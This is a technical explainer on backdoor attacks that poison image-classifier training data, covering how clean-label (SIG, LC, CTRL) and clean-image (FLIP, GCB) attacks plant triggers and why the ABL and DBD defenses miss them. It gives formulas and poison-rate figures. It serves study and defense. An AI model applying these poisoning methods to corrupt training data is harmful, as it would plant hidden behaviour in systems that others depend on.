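# Why clean-label and clean-image backdoors evade self-supervised and loss-based defenses

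## Backdoors in training data, and how attacks and defenses are scored

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable weights. The network uses the picture's pixels to compute a probability for each label, then returns the most probable one. A backdoor is a hidden rule in the network that makes it return a label chosen by an attacker when a picture carries a certain mark or property, called the trigger. The network classifies other pictures normally. An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering a small part of the examples the network learns from, without modifying the network directly.

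Each of these examples is an image with a label. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs used in much backdoor research, has ten classes, including birds, deer and trucks. It contains 50,000 training images, exactly 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Training begins with random weights. A training program feeds the network a batch of images, compares its output probabilities with the labels, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that makes the labels more probable. It repeats this batch by batch, passing through the whole training set many times. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) make 200 passes over CIFAR-10, and the trained network classifies 92.57% of the test images correctly.

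The usual measure of how far the probabilities are from the labels is the cross-entropy loss. For one training example it is

loss = −log *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the label attached to the image, and the logarithm is the natural one. If the network gives that label a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. If it gives the label only 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. A network that has learned nothing yet and gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 on every image.

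Examples with a higher loss also have a stronger effect on the weights during training. As the network's raw score for the labeled class rises slightly, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − *p*, which is 0.95 for the badly fitted example and 0.01 for the well fitted one. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) makes use of the large influence that hard-to-classify examples have on the trained network. Here *p* is the probability of the attached label, whether or not that label is true. A photograph of a truck labeled "deer" has a high loss until the network learns some way to classify it as a deer, and training pushes the network to do so.

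### The plain case: BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a network that classifies US traffic signs. They copied some of the stop-sign photographs in the training set, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the bottom of each sign, and labeled the copies as speed-limit signs. After training on the originals and the copies together, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on unaltered data. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a buyer who checked only the average would see little wrong. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

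The network learns the square because relying on it is the easiest way to reduce the loss on the mislabeled copies. Those copies otherwise look like stop signs, and the correctly labeled stop signs in the set keep training the network to classify such shapes as "stop". As Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) point out in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, the added pattern is all that separates images of the same class with different labels.

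The attacker in *BadNets* is an outside firm that trains the network for a customer, so it can do much more than poison data. In some of their experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings for the attack to work. Much of the later work assumes a weaker attacker, who can only alter part of the training set, while the victim chooses the network and trains it. The defender has the whole training set but does not know the trigger, the target class (the class the attacker wants the network to predict), or whether anyone has tampered with the data.

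This weaker attacker is also more plausible. Training a large network takes more images than most organisations can gather and check themselves. Practitioners therefore use third-party datasets, crawl the web or pay others to collect data, as Dao, Doan and Wong note in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*.

### What the attacker changes

Once the attacker's only lever is the data, the natural way to sort attacks is by which half of a training example they alter.

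*BadNets* adds a trigger to the image and changes the label to the target class, which makes it a dirty-label attack. Anyone who supplies finished pairs of images and labels could carry it out. Its weakness is that the poisoned samples (those the attacker has altered) are plainly mislabeled. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to compute the loss of 50,000 training examples, of which 100 were poisoned. The 300 or so examples with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. A person who looked through the high-loss images would notice that something was wrong.

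In a clean-label attack, such as SIG or CTRL, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves every label correct. The attacker might post doctored photographs where others will collect them. An honest annotator who sees a bird will still label it "bird", so the attacker doesn't need to influence the labeling. In an example from Dao and colleagues, the attacker wants a company's face recognition system to identify an employee as the chief executive when the employee wears a particular pair of sunglasses.

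But correct labels also make the attack harder. If an image of a bird contains a trigger and is labeled "bird", the network can fit the label from the bird alone, so training does little to make it learn the trigger. Turner and colleagues tried the *BadNets* attack using only correctly labeled images. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack passed 50% success for only one choice of target class. Clean-label attacks therefore need another technique, a great many poisoned images, or both.

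Clean-image attacks, such as FLIP and GCB, change only the labels in a training set and leave the images as they were. Nobody adds a trigger, so the attacker has to find a feature already in the images that can serve as one. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives the example of an annotator who assigns the same wrong label to every photograph taken on a cloudy day. A network trained on the result may learn to associate clouds with that label. The same paper describes an obvious setting for the attack, a company that gathers its own photographs and sends them out for labeling. The company may think itself safe because it trusts its images.

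*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), which introduced FLIP, considers corrupted labels from crowd workers and from knowledge distillation, in which an existing "teacher" network supplies the labels for training a new "student" network. Researchers had treated distillation as a defense, with some reason. When Jha et al. put an ordinary backdoor into a teacher, it fired on 99.8% of triggered images in the teacher but only 0.2% in the student. They then designed labels specifically to transfer a backdoor, and the student acquired it.

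Attacks also differ in whether the trigger stays the same. The yellow square is identical on every sign, which gives a defender one pattern to look for. A dynamic trigger varies from image to image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a second network to draw a new pattern for each picture. On CIFAR-10, a picture with its own pattern produced the attacker's answer 99.3% of the time, while a picture with another picture's pattern still got its correct label 88.2% of the time. Their attacker controls the training, but the attacker in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) needs to control only the data. That attacker hides a short text representing the target label as faint noise in each poisoned picture, then gives the poisoned dataset to the user. Both attacks change labels as well as images, so they count as dirty-label attacks.

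| Kind of attack | Images | Labels | Who could carry it out | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, fixed trigger | Same trigger added | Changed to the target class | A supplier of labeled data | BadNets |
| Dirty-label, dynamic trigger | A different trigger in each | Changed to the target class | A supplier of labeled data; for some attacks, an outside trainer | Input-aware and sample-specific attacks |
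| Clean-label | Trigger added within the target class | All correct | A source of images that others label | SIG, CTRL |
| Clean-image | Untouched | Some changed | An outside annotator or a corrupted teacher network | FLIP, GCB |

### Scoring an attack, and a defense

Two figures describe a victim model, the network trained on the poisoned data. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of ordinary test images that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that it assigns to the target class. Write *f* for the network, *T*(*x*) for image *x* with the trigger added, *y* for the true class and *t* for the target class. Then

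CA = P[*f*(*x*) = *y*] and ASR = P[*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t*, given that *y* ≠ *t*].

An attacker wants both clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR) to be high, since a network with poor CA may never be used. A defender wants high CA and low ASR, and needs to look at the two together because discarding most of the training set would remove many backdoors but also make the classifier useless.

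*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), defines ASR without the condition that *y* ≠ *t*. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images belong to the target class, so under that definition a network with no backdoor would score about 9 or 10% just by classifying them correctly. Dey and Islam instead count only triggered images from one source class, the class that the attacker wants misread. Even then, a network that they trained on correct labels classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as "cat", but only 0.1% of triggered trucks as "deer". An ASR of 6% may therefore indicate a surviving backdoor in one experiment and ordinary confusion between dogs and cats in another.

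The third figure is the poison rate, the share of training examples that the attacker alters, but papers divide by different totals. If a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 alters 2,500 of the 5,000 images in the target class, the rate is 50% of that class but 5% of all 50,000 training images. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced GCB, divides by the source pool, meaning all images outside the target class. On CIFAR-10 the pool holds 45,000 images, so the paper's 0.5% rate comes to 225 changed labels.

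Poison rates in the same comparison can be shares of different sets of images. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests eleven attacks against a range of defenses, with a poison rate of 50% for clean-label attacks and 5% for all others. A clean-label attack can only use images from the target class, which is a tenth of CIFAR-10, so the 50% must be a share of that class. Both rates therefore come to 2,500 images.

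### Learning from images without labels

If labels may be false, one option is to learn as much as possible without them. Self-supervised learning does this by training an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features. In a common version, the training program makes two altered views of each photograph, for example by cropping it in two different places, flipping one copy and shifting the colours. It then adjusts the encoder's weights so that the two views get similar features. Because an encoder could achieve this by giving every picture the same features, the program also pushes apart the features of different photographs. One way is to treat the task as a kind of classification, in which the network has to pick out a view's partner from all the other views in the batch. The loss is again −log *p*, where *p* is now the probability of the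 right partner. To do well, the encoder has to record what survives cropping and recolouring, which in practice includes much of what distinguishes a truck from a deer. Labels are needed only afterwards, to train a classifier on the features.

A self-supervised defense starts from such an encoder, so that wrong labels cannot shape the features. A loss-based defense tracks the training loss of each example and flags suspicious ones by how high the loss is or how fast it falls. Either can work well against *BadNets*. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Xu and colleagues, BadNets had an ASR of 93.8% with no defense, 1.1% under the loss-based defense ABL, and 2.6% under the self-supervised defense DBD. Another dirty-label attack, Blend, which mixes a faint second picture into the image, got past DBD completely. SIG, which changes only images, kept an ASR of 97.5% under DBD, and FLIP, which changes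 only labels, kept 99.6% under ABL. Why do SIG and FLIP defeat defenses that stop BadNets, when changing only the image or only the label gives the attacker less control than changing both?

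## How SIG, CTRL, FLIP and GCB plant a backdoor

In *BadNets*, the false label creates a high loss, and the yellow square gives the network an easy way to reduce it. An attacker who can change only the image or only the label has to find a substitute for the other change, and that substitute affects what traces a defender can look for.

### Making correct labels teach a trigger: LC and SIG

The label-consistent attack (LC), which later comparisons use alongside SIG and CTRL, supplies the missing loss directly. Since a network can classify a correctly labeled bird without the trigger, Turner and colleagues made the bird harder to classify. They took a separate network, trained beforehand, and searched for the small change to the pixels that raised its loss the most:

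*x*_adv = the image *x*′ that maximises *L*(*x*′, *y*), among all images within distance ε of *x*.

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its true class and *L* the loss. The limit ε keeps the change small enough that a person still sees a bird. Turner and colleagues set it to 300, measured as Euclidean distance over pixel values from 0 to 255. That is a change of about 5 per value if spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. They then added a small black-and-white pattern and kept the label "bird". Because the bird is now harder for the victim model to recognize, the pattern is the simplest remaining clue to the label.

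With 75 such images, or 1.5% of the target class, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 50% for five of the ten possible target classes. The same pattern on unmodified bird images had no useful effect with fewer than 300 images.

The attack's strength depends on how the image is made hard to classify. Turner and colleagues also tried blending each target-class image slightly towards another class with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones. This worked less well than the pixel search, especially when they allowed larger changes. They argue that the blended images are blurry and have few clear features of any class, so the classifier learns to use the trigger only when there is little else to go on. The pixel search instead adds features of a wrong class, so the classifier learns to follow the trigger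 against contrary evidence, as it must at test time, when the trigger is on a clear image of a truck. Results with random noise fit this explanation. Adding a little noise to the poisoned images generally strengthened the attack, while adding a lot, which wipes out the image's own features, made it ineffective.

Ordinary training also crops and flips images at random, which made a pattern in one corner almost useless. Copying it into all four corners solved the problem. Turner and colleagues could also make the pattern faint in the training images and fully visible at test time, when nobody inspects the image for labeling. Wherever the faint version succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength version succeeded almost always. SIG and CTRL also use a fainter pattern in training than at test time.

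SIG leaves the content of the image alone and relies on numbers. Barni and colleagues add a faint wave to a sizeable share of the target class. For the pixel in row *i* and column *j* of an image with *m* columns, the added value is

*v*(*i*, *j*) = Δ sin(2π*jf*/*m*),

where Δ is the strength of the wave and *f* the number of cycles across the image. The value depends only on the column, so the wave appears as vertical stripes. On traffic signs 32 pixels wide, Barni and colleagues used Δ = 20 and *f* = 6, which gives six light-dark cycles and changes no pixel by more than 20 out of 255. They added the stripes to 20% of the images of one sign and left every label correct.

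Every striped sign in the training set has the same label, so the stripes predict that label perfectly. The network can classify most of these signs without the stripes, but each striped image still makes it rely on them a little more. Barni and colleagues wanted the stripes to be sufficient, but not necessary, for the network to predict the target class. If the attacker stripes too few images, the network doesn't learn the pattern, but with too many it stops learning what the sign itself looks like. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the whole target class with LC, the network misclassified every ordinary image of that class.

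The 2019 paper is now best known for its stripes, but most of its experiments used handwritten digits and a ramp that brightens the background steadily from left to right. Barni and colleagues chose the ramp because digits have a plain dark background, where the network can easily detect a gradual change that people overlook. The network could hardly detect the ramp in textured photographs, so they used stripes for the traffic signs.

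On digits, success depended heavily on which class was poisoned and how much of it. With 20% of the target class poisoned and the same ramp strength at test time as in training, 77% of other digits were classified as a "2", but only 23% as a "4". Poisoning 40% of the fours raised the rate for "4" to 69%, and a ramp more than twice as strong at test time raised it to 92%. The attack weakened quickly when less than 20% of the class was poisoned. On traffic signs, the ASR ranged from 26% to 93%, depending on the target sign and the strength of the stripes at test time. Those figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because they average over only the seven classes where it worked best. Barni and colleagues estimate that an attack that leaves labels correct must alter roughly ten times as many images as a dirty-label attack.

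Being able to add the stripes to any sign later partly makes up for this. The attacker alters only the target class, so they don't need to choose a source class in advance.

### A trigger for training without labels: CTRL

LC and SIG depend on the model learning to link the trigger to a correct label. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2023), Li, Pang and colleagues designed CTRL to attack encoders trained without labels. Suppose the target class is "truck" and the attacker adds a trigger to some of the truck photographs. Self-supervised training gives two altered views of the same photograph similar features, so the encoder learns to associate the trigger with the features of a truck. It then gives a photograph of a bird with the trigger similar features to a truck, and a classifier trained on the encoder's features labels the bird "truck", even though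 all the labels in the classifier's training data were correct.

For this to happen, the trigger has to survive the random crops and colour changes that produce the two views. Li and colleagues showed this with an older attack that uses a small square patch. When the patch was placed at random positions, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was between 33% and 53%, depending on the self-supervised method. When it was fixed in the lower-right corner, where a crop easily removes it, the ASR fell to between 10.5% and 11.2%, about what guessing would give.

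CTRL therefore spreads its trigger over the whole picture. The attacker separates the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and changes only the colour channels because people notice small changes in colour less. The attacker divides these channels into blocks and uses a discrete cosine transform to rewrite each block as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. The attacker then increases the strength of two chosen frequencies, by 50 in Li and colleagues' experiments, and converts everything back into an ordinary image. This adds a fine repeating colour pattern that is still hard to see when magnified twentyfold. Because the pattern repeats, most crops contain plenty of it. At test time, Li and colleagues used the same pattern at a strength of 100.

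The CTRL paper tested its attack on CIFAR-10 with three self-supervised methods, poisoning 1% of the training set. The attack success rate (ASR) was 85.3% with SimCLR, 74.9% with SimSiam and 61.9% with BYOL, while clean accuracy (CA) stayed between 80% and 82%. On a harder dataset of 100 ImageNet classes, the ASR ranged from 20.4% to 39.2%. The paper's headline ASR of 99% on CIFAR-10 requires a much stronger trigger at test time, with a strength of 250 compared with 50 in the poisoned training images.

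The encoder also mattered. With SimCLR, replacing the usual ResNet-18 with the smaller ShuffleNet-V2 cut the ASR from 85.3% to 38.3%. Li and colleagues describe CTRL as insensitive to the encoder model, which seems overstated. But the attacker needed no knowledge of the encoder or the training method, and in most of these tests the trigger worked far more often than chance.

### Relabeling images that share a feature: CIB and CIBA

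An attacker who controls only the labels can't add a trigger to the training images. The simplest solution is to relabel images that already have something in common, as in the example of the cloudy days. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes one such attack, CIB, which targets classifiers that list every object in a picture. CIB falsifies the labels of images that contain a chosen combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. The paper also introduced its own method, CIBA, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels in the bottom-right corner of each image and relabels the 5% of images with the highest sums. At test time, the attacker adjusts the corner of a new image until its sum is high enough.

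CIB's attacker has to find or stage a scene with the right objects, while CIBA's attacker can alter any picture, though the attack then works less reliably. On CIFAR-10, a victim model assigned the target class to 89.9% of test images whose corners already had a high sum, but to only 48.2% of those with adjusted corners.

### Finding labels for a chosen trigger: FLIP

FLIP, by Jha and colleagues, lets the attacker choose the trigger first and then find false labels that will teach it to the network, even though the trigger never appears in the training images. This relies on the fact that a batch of training examples has only one lasting effect on a network, which is to change its weights. If clean images with well-chosen labels change the weights in nearly the same way as triggered images would, the network should end up with nearly the same backdoor.

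The attacker first trains "expert" networks on a conventionally poisoned copy of the data. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, Jha and colleagues took all 5,000 truck images, added a trigger to copies of them, labeled the copies "deer" and mixed them with the original training set. They trained 50 experts for 20 passes each and saved the weights along the way. The attacker uses these networks only as a record of how a network changes while it learns the backdoor, and never gives them to the victim.

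Next comes the search for labels. Each clean training image gets a soft label, which spreads its probability over all ten classes instead of naming one. The attacker's program picks a saved set of weights θ and takes two separate training steps from it. One step uses the expert's own batch, triggered trucks included, and leads to weights θ′. The other replaces each triggered truck with its clean original, uses the soft labels, and leads to weights φ′. The program then adjusts the soft labels to reduce

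‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖².

The numerator measures how far apart the two steps end. Dividing by the length of the expert's step keeps the large steps early in training from dominating. If the ratio were zero at every step, training on clean images with these labels would reproduce the backdoored expert exactly. In practice the match is imperfect, and the victim's training drifts away from the expert's.

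Annotators normally have to name one class per image, so the attacker finally rounds the soft labels to hard ones. Let ℓ(*i*, *c*) be the raw score behind the soft label of image *i* for class *c*, and let *yᵢ* be its true class. The image's score for rounding is

*s*(*xᵢ*) = max over *c* ≠ *yᵢ* of ℓ(*i*, *c*) − ℓ(*i*, *yᵢ*).

For each image, *s* is the raw score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus that of the true class. The attacker takes the images with the highest *s*, as many as the budget allows, and gives each one the label of its highest-scoring wrong class. All other labels stay correct.

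Jha and colleagues attacked a ResNet-32 using stripes like SIG's as the trigger, without adding the stripes to any training image. They needed to flip 1,000 labels, or 2% of the training set, for an ASR of 99.4% on striped trucks. Dey and Islam repeated the attack in 2026 with 1,500 flips, or 3%. They measured an average ASR of 99.73% over three runs and a CA of 89.47%, about three points below a network trained on correct labels.

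FLIP's success owes little to choosing trucks that look like the striped trigger. Jha and colleagues tested this by relabeling the images whose pixels most strongly matched the trigger. With 1,500 flips, this gave an ASR of 32.0%, compared with 23.0% for trucks picked at random and 99.8% for FLIP. They also compared the weight changes produced by FLIP's labels with those from clean and conventionally poisoned batches. At first, FLIP's changes pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean ones. After about 200 batches, close to one full pass through the data, they switched abruptly towards the poisoned ones.

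Most of the flipped images still come from one class and most receive the same new label, though the method does not require either. When Dey and Islam attacked a model to make it classify trucks as "deer", 1,297 of the 1,500 flipped images were trucks and 1,209 were relabeled "deer". When they attacked it to make it classify dogs as "cat", the counts were 1,416 dogs and 1,499 "cat" labels. If a defense relies on every poisoned sample having the same original class and the same new label, that assumption nearly holds for the dog attack but is noticeably wrong for the truck attack.

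Since roughly a quarter of all trucks carry a false label, the loss of clean accuracy should fall mostly on trucks. When Xu and colleagues tested FLIP with a single source class, average accuracy dropped by 1.7 points, but accuracy on the source class dropped by as much as 13.3. A victim who checks each class separately would be more likely to notice the damage.

FLIP works better with some triggers than others. A trigger that recolours three pixels reached only 29.9% ASR with 1,500 flips. For a small patch in the corners, Jha and colleagues report 99.9%, but Dey and Islam got 32.4% in a single run of the same configuration. It is safer to base conclusions about FLIP on the stripes, since both groups got nearly identical results with them.

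Rounding also lowers the ASR. The attacker can skip it in knowledge distillation, where the victim accepts probabilities from a teacher network. On a ResNet-18, the soft labels reached an ASR of 98.7%, compared with 82.4% for 1,500 hard flips. Jha and colleagues then mixed the soft labels with the true ones. Even with 80% of the weight on the true class, the ASR was 86.1% and CA was less than half a percentage point below that of a cleanly trained network.

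### How much FLIP depends on knowing the victim

The experts imitate one kind of network, so FLIP might fail if the victim trains another. Jha and colleagues found only a modest loss between related designs. Labels made with ResNet-32 experts gave an ASR of 98.0% on a ResNet-18, and labels made with ResNet-18 experts gave 95.2% on a ResNet-32. On VGG-19, an older and much larger design, labels made with ResNet-32 experts reached 63.0%. Labels made with VGG-19 experts reached only 69.5% on the same network, so most of the weakness comes from VGG-19 itself rather than the mismatch. The largest mismatch they tried was a big pretrained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. When the victim retrained only its last layer, the ASR was 40%.

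Xu and colleagues reached a much harsher conclusion. They made FLIP labels at a 3% poison rate with experts from the PreActResNet family. The attack's ASR was 86.3% on a PreActResNet18 and 3.4% on ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. They write that FLIP failed on all the other architectures they tried.

The two papers tested somewhat different attacks. Jha and colleagues changed the architecture for an attack with trucks as the only source class, whereas Xu and colleagues required the trigger to work on all nine classes other than the target. Jha and colleagues also attacked all nine classes, with an ASR of 95.6% at 1,500 flips, but only with matching architectures. An attack that has to cover many classes may tolerate less mismatch between architectures. On present evidence, FLIP transfers well between similar ResNets when it has one source class and is unreliable on very different networks.

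Access to the training images matters more. An attacker who saw 80% of them achieved 98.5% with 1,500 flips, but one who saw 20% achieved only 21.8%. The attack needs little computing power, at least on CIFAR-10. Jha and colleagues estimate that producing one expert and one set of labels takes just under an hour on a single graphics processor, and a single expert was enough for 99.5%.

### Finding a trigger already in the data: GCB

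Like CIB and CIBA, GCB uses a trigger that some training images already have. Xu and colleagues train a system to find a trigger that a victim model will learn from very few false labels, instead of picking one by hand. They set three conditions for the trigger.

*Existence* means the variation has to occur naturally in the training images, since the attacker cannot add it. *Separability* means images with the variation must be easy to tell from images without it, so that a handful of relabeled examples is enough. *Irrelevancy* means the variation should have little to do with what distinguishes the classes. If the system chose "has wings", for example, the false labels would interfere with learning what a bird is, and clean accuracy would fall.

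The system that looks for such a variation is a conditional InfoGAN, an extension of the GAN with a third network. The generator *G* takes a real image *x*, its class *y* and a code *c* that is randomly 0 or 1, and redraws the image in one of two styles depending on the code. The discriminator *D* estimates the probability that an image is real. The recogniser *Q* looks at a redrawn image and guesses which code produced it. Writing *x̂* = *G*(*x*, *c*, *y*) for the redrawn image, the objective is

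*V* = E[log *D*(*x*, *y*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*x̂*, *y*))] − λ E[log *Q*(*c* | *x̂*, *y*)],

where E is an average over images and codes. The discriminator's weights change to increase *V*, and those of the generator and recogniser change to reduce it.

The two terms with *D* are the standard adversarial loss of a GAN. They train the generator to produce images that could pass for real ones, which serves existence. The term with *Q* is −log *p* again, where *p* is now the probability that the recogniser assigns to the correct code. Minimising it pushes the generator to draw two styles that are easy to tell apart, which serves separability. The weight λ sets the balance between these two goals, and Xu and colleagues used 0.25 for CIFAR-10. At 0.1 or less the ASR dropped substantially, and at high values the redrawn images had visible flaws.

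For irrelevancy, the program draws *c* without regard to the class and gives *y* to all three networks, so *c* has little use as a stand-in for the class and tends to capture variation within each class. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this. In practice, *c* mostly captured colour. On handwritten digits it captured stroke thickness, and in one CIFAR-10 run with a different learning rate it captured a frame around the image.

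To poison the data, the attacker runs the recogniser over the real training images outside the target class and scores each one by

*s*(*x*, *y*) = *Q*(*c* = 1 | *x*, *y*) − *Q*(*c* = 0 | *x*, *y*).

A high score means the untouched image already looks like the generator's style 1. The attacker changes the labels of the highest-scoring images to the target class. At test time, the generator redraws a new image in style 1. The attacker must supply that image's true class, which is easy for anyone who can see it.

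The relabeled photographs show the chosen property to varying degrees, often weakly, while the redrawn test images show it strongly. This resembles the faint and strong triggers of the clean-label attacks, except that the faint version occurs naturally in the photographs. Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the ASR that depends on how closely the redrawn images match the relabeled ones.

The attack needs few false labels. On CIFAR-10, falsifying 45 labels (0.1% of the source pool) gave an ASR of 98.5%, and falsifying 450 (1%) gave 100%. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 500 training images in each, is harder to attack. The ASR there was 45.9% at a poison rate of 0.1% and 96.7% at 1%.

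Xu and colleagues say that GCB lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than half a point, but the drop may be larger. Their tables list 92.6% for a victim at the 1% rate and 93.9% for a network trained on clean data in a separate experiment. Even a 1.3-point drop would be less than half the drop Dey and Islam measured for FLIP.

Removing one part of the system at a time shows which parts the attack depends on. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 at three poison rates, as shares of the source pool:

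| Version of GCB | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Without the discriminator | 9.0% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| Without the recogniser's loss | 42.9% | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| Without class information | 98.9% | 93.1% | 85.3% |

Without the discriminator the attack fails, probably because the generator then finds changes that only its partner *Q* can recognise, and a victim trained on real photographs never learns them. The version without the recogniser's loss gives only limited evidence about separability, because Xu and colleagues had no scores to select images by and relabeled the darkest ones instead. The result shows that darkness is a poor trigger, but another hand-picked property might work better.

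Leaving out the class information hardly reduces the ASR on CIFAR-10, but ASR doesn't measure irrelevancy. Xu and colleagues also redrew every training and test image in style 1, kept the true labels, and trained a new network on the result. It classified 91.2% of the redrawn test images correctly, close to the 93.9% for ordinary images. When the generator had no class information, accuracy fell to 14.3%, because the generator drew nearly the same picture for every input. A trigger that replaces the whole image can still fool a classifier, but anyone who looks at the picture would see that it had been altered.

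GCB also depends much less than FLIP on knowledge of the victim. At a 1% poison rate, its ASR was above 90% on all four architectures and every dataset in Xu and colleagues' comparison. On ViT-B-16, GCB reached 100%, while FLIP reached 3.4% with three times the poison rate. An attacker who saw only a tenth of CIFAR-10 still reached 90.3% with GCB. The difference makes sense because FLIP fits its labels to the training path of particular networks, while GCB looks for a property of the images that almost any network can learn, such as a colour cast.

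GCB was less potent than CIB on VOC07, a collection of photographs with several objects each. At a 5% poison rate, CIB had an ASR of 87.5% and GCB 67.5%. But CIB also reduced the victim's ability to recognise the source class. Average precision on that class, which measures how well the network ranks images that contain it above those that don't, was 74.8% under CIB and 93.5% under GCB.

### What the attacker alters

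"Clean-image" describes only the training set. All the clean-image attacks except CIB normally alter the picture at test time, and GCB redraws it completely.

| Attack | Training images | Training labels | Test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC | Target-class images made harder to classify, with a small pattern added | All correct | Same pattern, often stronger |
| SIG | Faint stripes on target-class images | All correct | Same stripes, often stronger |
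| CTRL | Faint repeating colour pattern on target-class images | All correct; the encoder uses none | Same pattern, stronger |
| CIB | Untouched | False where chosen objects appear together | Untouched, but must contain those objects |
| CIBA | Untouched | Target class for images with a high corner sum | Corner pixels adjusted |
| FLIP | Untouched | Best wrong class for the highest-scoring images | Trigger of the attacker's choice, such as stripes |
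| GCB | Untouched | Target class for the highest-scoring images | Whole image redrawn, often with shifted colours |

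## How loss-based and self-supervised defenses work

ABL, the loss-based defense, and DBD, the self-supervised one, both work without a separate set of trusted images. The defender trains on all the labels from the start with ABL, but trains without them at first with DBD.

### ABL: unlearning what the network fits fastest

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, trained a network on each version, and tracked the average loss of the poisoned and clean examples separately. With every attack, the loss on the poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on the clean ones during the first few passes through the data. With six of the attacks, it was almost zero after two passes. SIG was one of the three slower ones.

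They attribute this to the attacker adding a very easy task to a hard one. A trigger predicts the target class every time, whereas photographs of birds vary widely and some look like other things. In these measurements, loss also fell faster for stronger attacks.

The obvious defense would be to delete whatever has a low loss after, say, five passes. Li and colleagues give two reasons why this fails. The fast fall is an average, so some poisoned samples still have a high loss at that point, and with certain attacks 50 or 100 of them are enough for a backdoor. If the defender waits longer, many clean images have low losses too. ABL therefore changes the training itself, to keep the two groups apart. For the first 20 passes the training program minimises

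*L*₁ = average over all examples of sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ,

where ℓ is the training loss of one example and γ is a threshold, set to 0.5. While an example's loss is above 0.5, the sign is positive and training reduces the loss as usual. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the sign turns negative and training pushes the loss back up, a step known as gradient ascent. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the attached label a probability of 0.61, so it never becomes very sure of most clean images. The poisoned samples slip below the threshold anyway, because their losses fall so much faster.

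The defender then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. When BadNets had poisoned 10% of the training set, using the threshold raised the share of isolated images that were poisoned from 26% to 100%.

Even a perfectly chosen 500 leaves 4,500 poisoned samples in the training set. The defender nevertheless trains for another 60 passes on the full dataset, which improves clean accuracy (CA) and does nothing to stop the backdoor. Only in the last 20 passes does the loss change to

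*L*₂ = (average ℓ over the other 99%) − (average ℓ over the isolated 1%).

Minimising *L*₂ keeps the network accurate on most of the data while raising its loss on the isolated images. Those images share a trigger and a label, so the quickest way to raise their loss is to break the link between trigger and label, which also makes the poisoned samples that were not isolated ineffective. *L*₂ gives equal weight to the average loss of each group, so each isolated image counts about 99 times as much as any other image.

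ABL depends heavily on this last step, unlearning. When Li and colleagues instead deleted the 500 isolated images and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets was still 100%. Deleting 20% of the dataset and retraining left an ASR of 11.2%, whereas ABL reduced it to 3.0% by unlearning only 1%. With half the training set poisoned, ABL still reduced the ASR to 5.0% for BadNets and 27.3% for Blend. Isolating more than 1% removes backdoors more thoroughly but lowers clean accuracy, because the network also unlearns more clean images.

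ABL isolates examples with a low loss, so an example that the network fits poorly stays in the training set with its label intact. Later descriptions sometimes reverse this. In their review of earlier defenses, Xu and colleagues write that ABL down-weights samples with higher training losses, although their introduction correctly says that it detects samples whose loss falls faster.

### What the ABL paper reported on clean-label attacks

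ABL worked very well against the two clean-label attacks in its original tests. On CIFAR-10, with a stated poison rate of 10%, it cut the ASR of SIG from 99.5% to 0.1% and that of the label-consistent attack (LC) from 99.8% to zero. At a stated rate of 1%, the attacks reached only 62.1% and 54.4% without a defense, and ABL reduced both to almost zero. On traffic signs, it cut SIG's ASR from 97.1% to 5.1%.

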